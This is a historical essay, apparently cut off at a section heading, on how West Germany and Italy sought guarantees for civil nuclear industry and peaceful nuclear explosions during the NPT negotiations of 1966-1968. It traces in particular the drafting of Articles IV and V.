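# West German and Italian demands on peaceful use, duration and withdrawal in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

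## What did the treaty ask of West Germany and Italy, and how could they influence its text?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits most of the world's states not to acquire nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it, and other governments, including those of West Germany and Italy, mostly had to react to wording that the two had already discussed. West Germany and Italy were both US allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), had no nuclear weapons of their own, and had built up civil nuclear industries. From late 1966, when they first saw the new draft, until they ratified the treaty in 1975, their governments sought protection for those industries, access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, a limit on the treaty's duration and an easier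 way to withdraw.

### The bargain

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of its industrial capability. According to the internal history of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which led the American side of the negotiations, US officials first meant to count any state that had exploded a device by the day the treaty opened for signature. British and Canadian diplomats pointed out that India could then explode one before that day and join as a nuclear-weapon state, so the Americans chose a date that had already passed.

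Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that they divert no nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, these states get a recognised right to peaceful use of nuclear energy (Article IV), a promise of access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions (Article V) and an undertaking by all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament (Article VI).

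The two sets of promises imposed very unequal burdens. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967) records that in January 1967 the West German ambassador in Washington, Heinrich Knappstein, remarked that Article I seemed to rule out every option. ACDA's director, William Foster, answered that existing US law followed the same principles. The Americans were therefore promising to keep doing what their own law already required.

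Article II also changed little for a country without reactors. It restricted "near-nuclear" states, whose industry could produce a weapon within a few years. According to a 1966 US intelligence estimate published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, West Germany was within two years of having enough fissile material for a bomb. In 1954 the West German government had promised its Western allies not to produce nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, it would make that promise to the Soviet Union as well.

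Italian officials objected above all to the permanence of the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Ambassador Sergio Fenoaltea told the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, in February 1967 that the treaty could make Italy permanently inferior, especially since no gradual nuclear disarmament would accompany it. This objection fits the long-run pattern described in the historian Leopoldo Nuti's *Italy's Nuclear Choices* (2011), in which Italian governments used nuclear policy to seek parity with the other European powers. Foreign Minister Amintore Fanfani told the Americans that he must do nothing that would let a later generation claim its country had been sold out.

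West Germany and Italy also had a commercial grievance, mainly about France. France belonged to Euratom, like them, and competed in the same markets, but as a nuclear-weapon state it would be exempt from the inspections they had to accept. Canadian officials similarly complained about competitors that would not have to accept IAEA safeguards.

### Two civil nuclear programmes

Italy lacked energy resources of its own, and in the 1950s its politicians and industrialists took up the US "Atoms for Peace" programme of civil nuclear assistance. *Nuclear Italy* (Bini and Londero, 2017) places the country among the most advanced in nuclear research by the mid-1960s. By 1965 Italy had completed three power stations with a combined capacity of roughly 600 megawatts: Latina, with a British gas-cooled reactor, and Garigliano and Trino Vercellese, with American light-water reactors. Latina used natural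 uranium, while the two American designs needed enriched uranium from the United States. Italian manufacturers worked largely under foreign licences, so they had less to sell abroad. The programme had also lost its main promoter, Felice Ippolito, who ran the national nuclear committee and was indicted in 1963 and then imprisoned. Bini and Londero treat the affair as in many ways a political decision about how Italy should modernise.

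West Germany had about half of Italy's nuclear capacity in 1967 but far more on order. A 15-megawatt station at Kahl had run since 1961 and an experimental heavy-water reactor at Karlsruhe since the mid-1960s. The first large plant, Gundremmingen, with about 250 megawatts, was just entering service. In 1967 utilities ordered two stations of more than 600 megawatts each, at Stade and Würgassen, from the German manufacturers Siemens and AEG. Both firms also sought export orders, and in 1968 Siemens won a contract for a reactor at Atucha in Argentina. The Atucha reactor used natural uranium, which appealed to customers who did not want to depend on American enrichment. West Germany's own light-water stations relied on American enrichment, and the United States supplied much of the reactor fuel for both West Germany and Italy while pressing them to accept the treaty.

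Both countries belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), along with France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Euratom bought nuclear fuel for its members and already inspected their civil plants. Soviet negotiators refused to accept its inspections in place of the IAEA's, so the draft treaty had no agreed safeguards article until January 1968.

### A seat in Geneva, and the way round through Washington

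The formal negotiation took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC), which had five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight nonaligned states. The US and Soviet representatives, Foster and Aleksei Roshchin for most of this period, presided as Co-Chairmen and settled the drafts in private. France never took up its seat, so the Western delegations were the American, British, Canadian and Italian.

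Membership gave Italy the right to speak and to propose amendments in public, and the other Western delegations took that seriously. At a meeting of the four Western delegations in February 1967, the Italian representative, Francesco Cavalletti, asked for a binding Anglo-American note to protect the possibility of a European nuclear force. Foster answered that some Italian concerns could go into the preamble, but that the Italians might kill the treaty if they voiced their other reservations openly. British and Canadian diplomats then pressed the Italian government hard in Rome, and the Italians agreed to keep quiet. However, ACDA's history lists an Italian amendment among those proposed after August 1967. By then Roberto Caracciolo had taken over in Geneva, and Egidio Ortona succeeded Fenoaltea in Washington the same year.

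West Germany had no seat in Geneva and did not join the United Nations until 1973, so its main channel was bilateral talks with the United States. In December 1966 US ambassadors gave the draft wording to the governments in Bonn, Rome, London and Ottawa and assured them that Washington had not yet committed itself. Contacts then became very frequent. A US chronology in the National Security Archive lists three conversations with West German officials on 27 January 1967 alone. In February Foreign Minister Willy Brandt met Rusk and Foster in Washington, and in March Foster travelled to Bonn.

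Through this channel, West Germany gained protection against being bound by amendments it opposed, though not the special status it had requested. On 8 March Knappstein brought a long list of changes to Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher. One was a special status for "civil nuclear powers", meaning states with reactors on their territory, so that other parties could not outvote them. Fisher replied that some 50 countries had reactors, which made the category nearly meaningless. But later that month the Americans offered to use the amendment rule of the Outer Space Treaty, under which an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. West German officials called this a "tremendous step" forward, and Article VIII of the final NPT follows the same principle.

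In the same reply, the Americans said they were willing to strengthen the wording on peaceful use but preferred to let nonaligned delegations propose the change later. The West Germans disliked this. This approach also makes it harder to tell which government secured which changes, since one that Bonn had requested in private could appear in the official record as another delegation's proposal.

West Germany and Italy could raise their concerns collectively through NATO's council and Euratom. The council discussed the draft on 1 February 1967 and again a week later. Washington wanted its allies not to object, rather than to approve. The Secretary-General, Manlio Brosio, summed up the second meeting by saying that strong reservations remained but nobody objected to further talks with Moscow. Euratom had more power to delay. Its members were not ready to discuss safeguards, so the Americans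 proposed to leave that article blank in the first draft they presented in Geneva. A counsellor at the West German embassy still complained that consultation was not negotiation, and that countries such as Germany and Italy should negotiate as equal partners.

### Why their consent mattered

The Soviet government cared more about West Germany than about any other potential signatory. According to ACDA's history, Soviet diplomats in the early 1960s concentrated on denying West German forces access to nuclear weapons, including access through the nuclear-sharing schemes then under discussion in NATO. In 1963 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said that an agreement would be worthwhile even without France or China, but he would probably not have said the same of one without West Germany. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* describes preventing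 a West German nuclear capability as a key concern of leaders in both East and West. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive, Rusk said that Moscow seemed less focused on Germany than before, but he added that some concern remained.

American officials wanted allied consent because forcing a treaty on the allies could damage NATO. Foster assured the West German science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, that he had told the Soviets there could be no treaty unless the allies agreed to it. Roshchin's conduct in Geneva suggests that he understood this. When he learned in February 1967 that some allies had not accepted Article I, he called it premature to present an agreed text. The ENDC, in which West Germany had no seat, went into recess from 23 March to 18 May because West German and Euratom hesitation had made the allied consultations take longer than expected.

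This leverage was more useful for delaying and rewording the treaty than for refusing it. West Germany relied on American protection, and the US ambassador in Bonn, George McGhee, reminded Brandt of this, mentioning the 7,000 nuclear warheads stored in the country. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (National Security Archive, 1967), a US briefing paper from April, observed that the Germans saw little benefit in the treaty but knew the pressure to sign would be tremendous. Foster doubted that either government would want the blame for killing the treaty, and advised setting their non-negotiable proposals aside. Italy's position was weaker, and Fisher expected the Italians to agree once the Germans did, since they would not want to be the only holdouts.

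Open disagreement at home weakened Bonn's bargaining, though perhaps it sometimes helped. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat, led a coalition with Brandt's Social Democrats from late 1966. In February 1967 he publicly accused the two superpowers of "nuclear complicity", while telling the Americans in private that he was trying to calm German opinion. Brandt came to favour signing as part of his policy of détente with the East. Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauß, who led the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party, promised Kiesinger in writing that he would "fight against" the treaty. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's commissioner for disarmament, handled much of the detailed negotiation. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* counts him among the opponents who preferred to ask what a "good NPT" would look like, implying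 that no one could achieve it. American negotiators therefore had to judge whether a given West German request was a condition for signing or a way to avoid signing. Kiesinger put off the decision until the election of September 1969, and Brandt, who succeeded him, signed the treaty.

### Drafts, signatures and ratifications

- **17 August 1965:** The United States submits a draft treaty to the ENDC.
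- **24 September 1965:** The Soviet Union submits its own draft to the UN General Assembly. The two differ chiefly over nuclear sharing in NATO.
- **24 August 1967:** The Co-Chairmen submit identical drafts, with the safeguards article left blank.
- **18 January 1968:** They submit a revised and complete draft, including safeguards.
- **11 March 1968:** They submit a joint draft, which goes on to the General Assembly.
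- **12 June 1968:** The General Assembly commends the final text, after a last round of changes at the end of May.
- **1 July 1968:** The treaty opens for signature in London, Moscow and Washington.
- **28 January 1969:** Italy signs.
- **28 November 1969:** West Germany signs, and adds a note and a statement setting out its conditions. Kuentzel (2014), in *Bonn und die Bombe*, reprints both.
- **5 March 1970:** The treaty enters into force without either state as a party.
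- **2 May 1975:** West Germany and Italy deposit their ratifications, after Euratom and the IAEA have agreed on how to divide the inspections. The long gap after Italy's signature is the puzzle that Nuti (2017), in *Italy as a Hedging State*, sets out to explain.

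## What guarantees did they seek for civil nuclear industry, and what did Article IV give them?

The draft that US ambassadors handed to allied governments in December 1966 placed no limits on reactors, fuel or civil research. It banned nuclear explosives, including those for civil engineering, and American officials said everything else would still be allowed. Foster told Knappstein on 18 January 1967 that the treaty would not limit peaceful nuclear cooperation. The West German and Italian governments did not consider an oral assurance enough. They worried about the treaty's side effects on their industries and about what other parties might later claim it meant.

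### Four fears

Spin-off is civil technology that a country gains as a by-product of military nuclear research. A state with a weapons programme pays for enrichment plants, materials research and the training of physicists out of its defence budget, and its companies can then use the results in civil products. If the treaty reserved weapons work for five states, firms elsewhere would have to pay for the same knowledge themselves or do without it. French firms would keep their advantage over West German and Italian competitors. This fear had some basis. The pressurised-water reactor, which was already running at Trino Vercellese and which Siemens was about to build at Stade, descended from the US Navy's submarine reactors. The American plants that enriched its fuel had originally produced uranium for bombs.

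West German officials also feared limits on research. Article II forbids the manufacture of nuclear weapons but does not define when preparation becomes manufacture. Uranium enrichment, plutonium separation and plutonium-fuelled fast reactors all have civil uses but also bring a state closer to a weapon. A hostile government could therefore accuse a German laboratory of breaching the treaty. Bonn expected such accusations from Moscow, and in April 1967 it asked for a "non-defamation" clause in the preamble to stop Soviet propaganda against West Germany. The Americans refused because the clause would restrict freedom of expression.

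A cut in fuel supply was a more immediate danger because both countries depended on American enrichment. The safeguards article that Washington circulated in January 1967 would have forbidden every party to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards covered the material. If Euratom and the IAEA could not agree on inspections, the treaty might bar the United States from fuelling its allies' power stations, even though the stations themselves would remain legal.

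The remaining fear was that the treaty would hinder cooperation with third countries. Siemens and AEG wanted to export reactors, and West German institutes worked with foreign partners. Another party to the treaty could object that a sale or joint project was helping the other country towards a bomb. Even a weak objection might delay a contract long enough for a competitor to win it.

### Bonn asks for binding interpretations

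Schnippenkötter had discussed spin-off with ACDA officials in October 1965, more than a year before Bonn saw the new draft. Brandt raised the issue in the Bundestag, the West German parliament, shortly before he travelled to Washington in February 1967. According to ACDA's history, he expressed concern that non-nuclear countries could not share in the spin-off from military programmes. He was also concerned about the ban on peaceful explosions, a subject that later got its own article.

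On 3 February the West German embassy delivered an aide-memoire, a diplomatic note stating its government's position. Much of it concerned the legal form of the American assurances. The United States had explained the draft orally and suggested that its explanations would appear in the record of the Senate's hearings. Bonn answered that a Senate record would not suffice under international law. It wanted the interpretations to be as binding as the obligations it would be accepting, for instance through an exchange of notes. The United States would then officially notify the Soviet government, without needing its consent, so that Moscow could not later claim to have understood the treaty differently.

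The note went further on four subjects, on which Bonn, according to ACDA's history, wanted a binding interpretation from the Soviets themselves. On the two civil subjects, Bonn wanted protection for German nuclear research and industry against "inadmissible intervention", and a guarantee that nobody could intervene against German cooperation with other countries in peaceful uses. The other two subjects were European integration and a possible European missile defence. This fits poorly with the statement that Soviet consent was unnecessary, but Bonn had a clear reason to involve Moscow on the civil points, because an American letter setting out Washington's view could not stop a Soviet diplomat from objecting to a reactor sale.

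Brandt met Rusk and Foster on 8 February. He showed little concern about peaceful explosions this time, but insisted on no discrimination against West Germany in peaceful nuclear development. He asked for a letter of interpretation, and Foster agreed to a formal note that the Soviets could see. Rusk added that there would be no treaty if Moscow denied the public American position.

Two weeks later the United States delivered a draft summary of its interpretations, which did little for industry. Five of its six points dealt with nuclear weapons, NATO and European unity. The sixth stated the rule that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, not with what it permitted. On 8 March Knappstein tried to tighten this rule so that the treaty would permit any action it did not "expressly and clearly" prohibit, which would have decided doubtful cases in West Germany's favour. The Americans accepted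 one small German change, about consultation in NATO, and rejected the rest.

Foster gave Roshchin the interpretations on 28 April as four questions and answers. They left out Bonn's two industrial points, and none addressed German research, fuel or exports. A month later Roshchin replied that the Soviet Union would not be bound by any unilateral interpretation of the treaty. Bonn therefore never obtained the Soviet commitment it had asked for in February.

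West German negotiators tried once more to get a binding text in April, when Schnippenkötter came to Washington and asked for a secret written understanding. According to ACDA's history, this request was about defence. It covered missile defences in Europe, a future European Defence Community, the possible dissolution of NATO, and a German veto over nuclear weapons stationed in the country or targeted on it. The Americans said that such an understanding was politically impossible and offered an oral statement in NATO's council instead. In the same talks they agreed to give assurances on nuclear fuel and were willing to put them in writing.

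### How much was spin-off worth?

American officials disputed the value of spin-off from the start. Foster told Brandt on 8 February that people had greatly exaggerated the industrial benefits of military nuclear programmes, and he offered evidence. The next day he and other senior ACDA officials met Egon Bahr, Brandt's close adviser, and gave the West Germans information showing that the United States had gained little from spin-off. They added that civil and weapons technologies were moving apart, so a country was much more likely to make progress by working on civil applications directly.

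The Americans had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the military origins of the pressurised-water reactor and of enrichment count against its broad form. But the treaty still allowed the parts of a military nuclear programme that had produced the largest civil spin-offs. West Germany and Italy could enrich uranium under safeguards and even build a naval reactor. They gave up research on explosive devices, and there the American argument is much stronger, because designing a warhead has little in common with designing a power station.

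Other governments shared the German concern. In November 1967 Nigeria proposed that the nuclear-weapon states give the other parties, through the IAEA, full information on the spin-off from nuclear explosives research, and let scientists from non-nuclear states work with their own scientists on nuclear explosive devices. The joint work would have been hard to reconcile with the nuclear-weapon states' promise in Article I not to help anyone make such devices.

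The critics got a clause in the preamble affirming the principle that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties for peaceful purposes. These benefits include "any technological by-products" that the nuclear-weapon states derive from developing nuclear explosives. The clause was in the August 1967 draft and remained in the final treaty. It is an aspiration, because the benefits "should be available" but no state is required to supply them. The word "any" also leaves open whether such by-products exist, which suited the American position. Nigeria's amendment would have turned the same idea into a duty and set out a procedure for it, but the Co-Chairmen did not adopt it.

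West German pressure probably influenced the clause. On 9 February, the day after Brandt's talk with Rusk and Foster, Foster told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States had prepared preamble language on peaceful uses. He said it was needed to win over the non-nuclear countries. Japan had also asked, in a note of 28 December 1966, that the treaty leave peaceful uses unaffected. But the reference to by-products is closer to the complaint Brandt had just made publicly than to Japan's general request.

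### The fuel letters

West Germany's most concrete gain was a written American assurance on nuclear fuel. Vice President Hubert Humphrey had told Brandt in late March that the United States would help with access to fuel once the safeguards question had been dealt with, and Rusk confirmed this in a letter on 17 April 1967. He wrote that the United States was prepared to supply plutonium or uranium enrichment services for West Germany's domestic reactors. It would do the same "for any reactors Germany may wish to export", under supply agreements between the United States and the final customer. Rusk sent Fanfani a similar letter the next day.

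The promise about exports partly eased the fear about third countries. Siemens could offer a foreign customer an enriched-uranium reactor with some confidence that the customer would get fuel for it. But the customer still needed its own agreement with the United States, so Washington kept control over each case.

Rusk's letter also limited the commitment to what American capabilities and the existing agreement between the United States and Euratom allowed, and made it subject to adequate safeguards and "the necessary legislative authority". Because adequate safeguards were still in dispute, a deadlock between Euratom and the IAEA could still interrupt supplies. The letter could not commit Congress either. It stated the policy of the administration then in office, and neither of the two allies to whom it was addressed could enforce it.

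The letter nevertheless worked politically. On the day Rusk sent it, Knappstein told Humphrey that West Germany's two main concerns, a commitment to further disarmament and protection for civil nuclear energy, had been "taken care of entirely". He had advised his government to support the treaty. Ten days later Brandt told the Bundestag that the United States had given written assurances on fuel. He said that West Germany's future as a modern state depended on peaceful nuclear development, and that the treaty would not hamper this development if the drafters took West Germany's suggestions into account.

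### Italy's questions

Italian diplomats raised peaceful use before the West German aide-memoire did. On 25 January 1967 Fenoaltea told Rusk and Foster that the treaty should provide for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and on 7 February he repeated Italy's concern that it might hinder civil nuclear progress. When Foster visited Rome in March, Fanfani gave him a memorandum by Italian nuclear scientists. ACDA's history reports three of their questions: whether the European countries could build a common uranium separation plant, on what conditions they could obtain nuclear fuel for ships, and what sanctions would follow a violation.

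A shared European separation plant, which enriches uranium, would have given Italy an alternative to American fuel, so a prohibition would have kept Italy dependent. The Americans replied in writing at the end of March that nothing in the draft would prevent such a plant or a nuclear-powered ship, provided they were under the safeguards the treaty required. On sanctions, they said that a breach of safeguards might lead other parties to withhold nuclear supplies. This confirmed that the treaty could affect Italy's fuel supply, but only in response to a violation.

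The reply allowed Europeans to build an enrichment plant but did not offer to help them build one. In the same month, American officials told the British that they would exclude American enrichment plants from a planned offer to accept IAEA inspection, because they did not want the technology to spread. An Italian planner could conclude that the treaty was no obstacle to European enrichment, but that Europe would have to develop the technology largely alone.

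Italy's question about warships was more awkward. It had for some time been asking the United States for nuclear fuel for a naval vessel, and wanted to know whether the treaty would prevent the sale. Propelling a warship is a military activity, so a right to peaceful use does not cover it, but a ship's reactor is not an explosive device either. In June 1967 Fisher recommended answering with a letter and a technical memorandum. He wanted to avoid anything that "smacks of a formal secret exchange of notes", which could cause trouble when the Senate considered the treaty.

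The memorandum stated that the treaty prohibited only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, and so did not prohibit supplying fuel for other military uses such as the propulsion of warships. Its last sentence added that this clarification concerned only the treaty, not other considerations about whether the United States would provide the fuel. The Italian embassy asked in July for that sentence to be deleted. An American official explained that it was not meant to prejudice the decision, but ACDA kept the wording, and Italy still had no promise of fuel.

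### Fanfani's proposal for cheap nuclear material

On 1 August 1967 Fanfani proposed that the nuclear powers agree to sell fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb, to non-nuclear countries for peaceful purposes at below the world price. Part of the payments would go into a United Nations fund for developing countries. This was a much larger demand than Italy's earlier questions about what the treaty would allow, because it would have made the nuclear powers compensate other countries for forgoing nuclear weapons.

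The plan served several Italian interests. Italy imported its enriched uranium and would have gained from a lower price and a second supplier. The transfers would have taken material from the superpowers' stocks, which fitted Italy's complaint that only the non-nuclear states were giving anything up. The contribution to the UN fund gave developing countries without reactors a reason to support the plan.

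The American delegation in Geneva called the plan an "unrealistic and unworkable grandstand play for non-aligned audiences". It considered the plan an expensive "bribe" for joining the treaty and expected that the United States would probably have to pay more than the Soviet Union. A cut-price scheme would presumably also have undercut American sales, since the United States was the main commercial supplier of enriched uranium to the West. Washington agreed that the plan was disadvantageous on balance but wanted to avoid offending the Italians, so ACDA told their embassy only that the plan raised serious problems.

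The Soviets also disliked the plan but preferred to let others defeat it. ACDA's history does not record their reasons, but cost must have been one, since they too would have had to sell below the market price. Washington and Moscow had discussed such transfers before. ACDA's summary volume lists "fissionable materials cutoff and transfer" among the American proposals of 1965 and 1966, under which both superpowers would stop producing such material for weapons and move some of their stocks to civil use. Moscow had not accepted that proposal. Fanfani's version asked for the transfer but, as ACDA's history summarises it, left out the halt in production, which mattered most to Washington.

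Neither superpower took up the proposal, and the final treaty makes no commitment on fuel prices. Peaceful nuclear explosions did not yet exist as a service, but the treaty does promise low charges for them.

### From the preamble to an operative article

American officials at first wanted to keep peaceful use in the preamble. Foster told NATO's council on 4 April that the treaty would specify what it prohibited, and that trying to list everything it permitted would be an "encyclopedic undertaking". A list also lets people argue that anything missing from it is forbidden. The West German ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, asked at the same meeting for a treaty article on peaceful uses. Schnippenkötter repeated the request in Washington a week later, and the Americans again refused to include such "permissive" matters. Bonn argued that the boundary of the prohibition was unclear, so a general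 rule that everything else was allowed could not settle a dispute over a particular laboratory or export.

Mexico had separately reached the same position, and by March 1967 its delegation in Geneva had proposed a treaty article on peaceful uses. On 22 March an Italian delegate told the Americans that Italy would probably not object to their presenting the draft if they supported, or at least did not oppose, this and other Mexican proposals. Italy could thus promote a provision it wanted without proposing it itself.

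The Soviet Union proposed the first text of Article IV in the superpowers' negotiation. On 25 April the Americans offered to add language on peaceful uses to the safeguards article, but Roshchin preferred a separate article and presented one on 20 May. Under his text, nothing in the treaty would affect the "inalienable right" of all parties, without discrimination, to carry out civil nuclear research and to produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, as long as they complied with Articles I and II. The text also protected their right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information and to contribute, alone or with other states, to the further development of civil applications.

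Foster wanted to hold the article back, though he did not object to its substance. He thought it would be more useful as a later concession to the non-nuclear states, since it was better for them to argue about peaceful uses than to attack mandatory safeguards. A week later he offered to consider a modified version if the Soviets accepted a preamble clause supporting research on automated safeguards. The Co-Chairmen agreed to this exchange in early June. West Germany gained from both parts of it, because its officials had asked for automated inspection, which would bring fewer foreign inspectors into German plants, and for the article on peaceful uses, which Washington had refused them in April.

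The article became Article IV of the draft treaty of August 1967. On 19 September Mexico proposed an amendment that stated the right to take part in the exchange of information in positive terms and gave parties in a position to do so "the duty to contribute" to the further development of civil nuclear energy. The American delegation feared that this duty would create an open-ended obligation to develop nuclear energy in non-nuclear countries. It recommended replacing the duty with the phrase "cooperate in contributing" and, if the Soviets rejected this, proposing only a right to contribute. Washington suggested that parties might also be "encouraged" to contribute. Fisher and Roshchin agreed in early October that the word "duty" was unacceptable, and Moscow accepted the redraft without change on 18 November.

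The new wording appeared in the draft of 18 January 1968. At the end of May, when the treaty was before the General Assembly, the Co-Chairmen strengthened the article again. All parties would now "undertake to facilitate" the exchange as well as having a right to take part in it. The exchange would now cover equipment and materials in addition to information.

| Version | Civil research, production and use | Exchange | Helping other states |
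|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet draft, May 1967, carried into the August draft | Treaty does not affect an existing right | Existing right to take part; information only | Existing right to contribute |
| Mexican amendment, September 1967 | Left as it stood | Right stated positively; information only | Duty to contribute, for parties able to do so |
| Joint draft, January 1968 | Unchanged | Right stated positively; scientific and technological information | Parties able to do so shall cooperate in contributing, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states |
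| Final text, June 1968 | Unchanged | Right to take part and undertaking to facilitate; equipment, materials and information | As in January, with consideration for developing areas |

The opening clause, which never changed, prevents anyone from reading the treaty as taking away states' existing freedom to build reactors, but it grants nothing new. It was useful to West Germany, which could cite an inalienable right if a civil laboratory came under accusation. But the right holds only in conformity with Articles I and II. If parties disagree about whether an activity amounts to manufacturing a weapon, the clause cannot settle the dispute, because it depends on the article they disagree about. The words "without discrimination" forbid singling out one party's civil programme, though they did not exempt West Germany from inspections that France could avoid.

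On exchange, the final text creates a right and a duty, both imprecise. The phrase "the fullest possible" leaves each supplier to judge what is possible, and the article specifies no quantity, price or deadline. A government that is refused a particular shipment can complain that the supplier is not facilitating the exchange, but it cannot point to an obligation to deliver that shipment. Suppliers must also comply with Article III, which prohibits supply without safeguards.

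The clause on helping other states is weaker still. It uses "shall", the language of obligation, but applies only to parties "in a position to do so" and requires them only to "cooperate in contributing" to peaceful nuclear development. A government can meet this requirement by doing very little, so in practice the clause is close to an aspiration. Peaceful uses were on the agenda again when the non-nuclear-weapon states met for their own conference in Geneva in August 1968.

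The change from right to duty also had a drawback for exporting countries. The Soviet draft had protected a party's right to contribute to nuclear development abroad, which was close to the guarantee Bonn had requested in February 1967 for cooperation with third countries. After the Co-Chairmen adapted Mexico's amendment, the operative article no longer stated that right explicitly, though under the preamble all parties are still "entitled" to contribute. The addition of equipment and materials in May 1968 made up for much of this, because a reactor manufacturer could now argue that its exports were part of an exchange in which every party had a right to participate.

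### Who deserves the credit?

The general idea of protecting peaceful use cannot be credited to West Germany or Italy. Japan asked for it before either country made a formal request, and the Ethiopian and Nigerian delegates in Geneva were also particularly concerned about it early in the 1967 session. American officials needed an assurance of this kind to attract signatures from any country that hoped to build reactors.

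In Geneva, Mexico proposed moving the peaceful-use guarantee from the preamble into an operative article. West Germany pressed for the change in Washington and in NATO, and the Soviet Union wrote the text. It is uncertain why Moscow granted what Washington had just refused. Roshchin had worried that proposals from the nonaligned states would attract support from opponents of the treaty in West Germany and Japan, so he may have wanted to satisfy both groups early. The Soviet Union also gave up little by granting the article. German pressure probably helped make the Americans receptive, but part of Bonn's influence may be hidden because the Americans preferred to leave such changes to nonaligned delegations.

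Mexico was responsible for most of the second paragraph of Article IV, and its September amendment was the source of both the positive statement of the right to exchange and the obligation on states able to help. These provisions mainly served countries that expected to receive assistance, while West Germany expected to sell reactors and could have a duty to contribute. Nigeria's parallel demand for cooperation added pressure, and Romania wanted the right to apply "on a basis of equality". The American delegation thought that its redraft of the Mexican text would meet Romania's point. Both superpowers rejected Brazil's version, which would have let every party develop peaceful explosive devices, because it contradicted the purpose of the treaty as they saw it.

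Bonn's best claim to have influenced the article rests on the words "equipment" and "materials". In June 1967 Georg von Lilienfeld, the minister at the West German embassy, asked Fisher why the Americans had dropped earlier language on the exchange of nuclear material and equipment by international organisations. Fisher replied that the phrase "alone or in cooperation with other States" in the new article already covered it. In July Belgium, another member of Euratom, drafted a safeguards article that protected the parties' right to exchange nuclear material and equipment and required inspectors to avoid hampering economic or technological development. Very similar wording appears in Article III.3 of the final treaty. The industrial states had been asking for the change to Article IV for almost a year when it was made in the General Assembly in May 1968, but developing countries had most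 of the votes there and their own reasons to want equipment and materials as well as information.

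## Why did peaceful nuclear explosions get an article of their own?

Article IV protects civil nuclear energy only within the limits of Articles I and II, which deny non-nuclear-weapon states every kind of nuclear explosive, even one meant for digging a harbour. In the 1960s many governments expected civil nuclear explosions to become a valuable tool, and they did not want to give them up without getting something in return. Article V therefore promises these states the benefits of civil explosions without giving them the devices.

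### What engineers hoped to do

A nuclear charge that fits down a borehole can release as much energy as tens of thousands of tons of chemical explosive. A shallow blast throws out a crater, and a row of charges fired together would cut a channel, while a deep blast leaves a cavity surrounded by shattered rock. Engineers hoped to store oil or gas in such cavities and to break up rock that held natural gas but released little of it to an ordinary well.

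The US Atomic Energy Commission started the Plowshare programme in 1957 to develop these uses. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation that negotiated the NPT, recalls in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the best-known project was a second Panama canal. In 1962 a 104-kiloton Plowshare charge moved about 12 million tons of earth in the Nevada desert and left a crater almost 400 metres wide, but it spread radioactive dust far beyond the site.

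The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 made such projects much harder because it permits only underground explosions, and prohibits even those if radioactive debris crosses a border. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for an exception for peaceful explosions but dropped the request when Khrushchev resisted, according to Timerbaev. By the time the NPT negotiators took up the subject, the test ban already ruled out blasting most canals and harbours.

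### Why a civil charge counts as a weapon

A civil nuclear charge needs the same plutonium or highly enriched uranium as a bomb and the same means of setting off an explosive chain reaction. Excavation even calls for a more advanced design than a simple bomb, because engineers want most of the energy to come from fusion, which produces less fallout but requires the technology of the hydrogen bomb. Inspection cannot solve the problem because, although inspectors can check that fuel remains in a reactor, they cannot verify that a finished explosive will be used only to move earth.

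American officials raised the issue in February 1966 because of hints that India might test a device and call it peaceful. Fisher told the other Western delegations that the treaty would be an "empty shell" if it let non-nuclear states carry out such explosions. He said that forbidding them would not be discriminatory, since the existing test ban already prohibited almost all useful peaceful explosions. According to ACDA's history, Lord Chalfont, Britain's disarmament minister, called the proposal unfair. He and the Canadian representative, General Burns, thought that a comprehensive test ban might solve the problem. Such a ban would also have treated all states alike if it had stopped American and Soviet civil explosions too. Chalfont persuaded Fisher to wait, and in March the Americans left the definition of "nuclear weapon" blank in their draft amendments.

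Washington meanwhile worked out what to offer in return. A telegram of 16 March argued that civil devices would cost so much to develop that other countries would lose little by doing without them. If the technology proved practical, the nuclear powers could explode devices for other countries for far less than it would cost them to make their own. In May Fisher defended the ban on political grounds, arguing that a country's first explosion, whatever its announced purpose, would show that it could make a weapon, and that its neighbours would react as they would to a bomb test.

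Fisher presented the ban and the offer to the ENDC on 9 August 1966. Under the offer, the nuclear power would keep the device in its own custody throughout, under international observation. Roshchin told the press that the statement was "thorough, accurate and forceful". Moscow had good reason to agree, because a civil exception would have given West Germany a legal route to a nuclear explosive.

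In March 1967 the Americans set out the offer as five principles, which Timerbaev lists. The nuclear powers would provide peaceful nuclear explosions "if and when" they became technically and economically feasible. Customers would obtain them through an international body, at a low price that excluded research costs. Governments would consult on the necessary change to the test ban, and the non-nuclear states would have a say in the conditions.

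### Bonn's brief complaint and Rome's agreement

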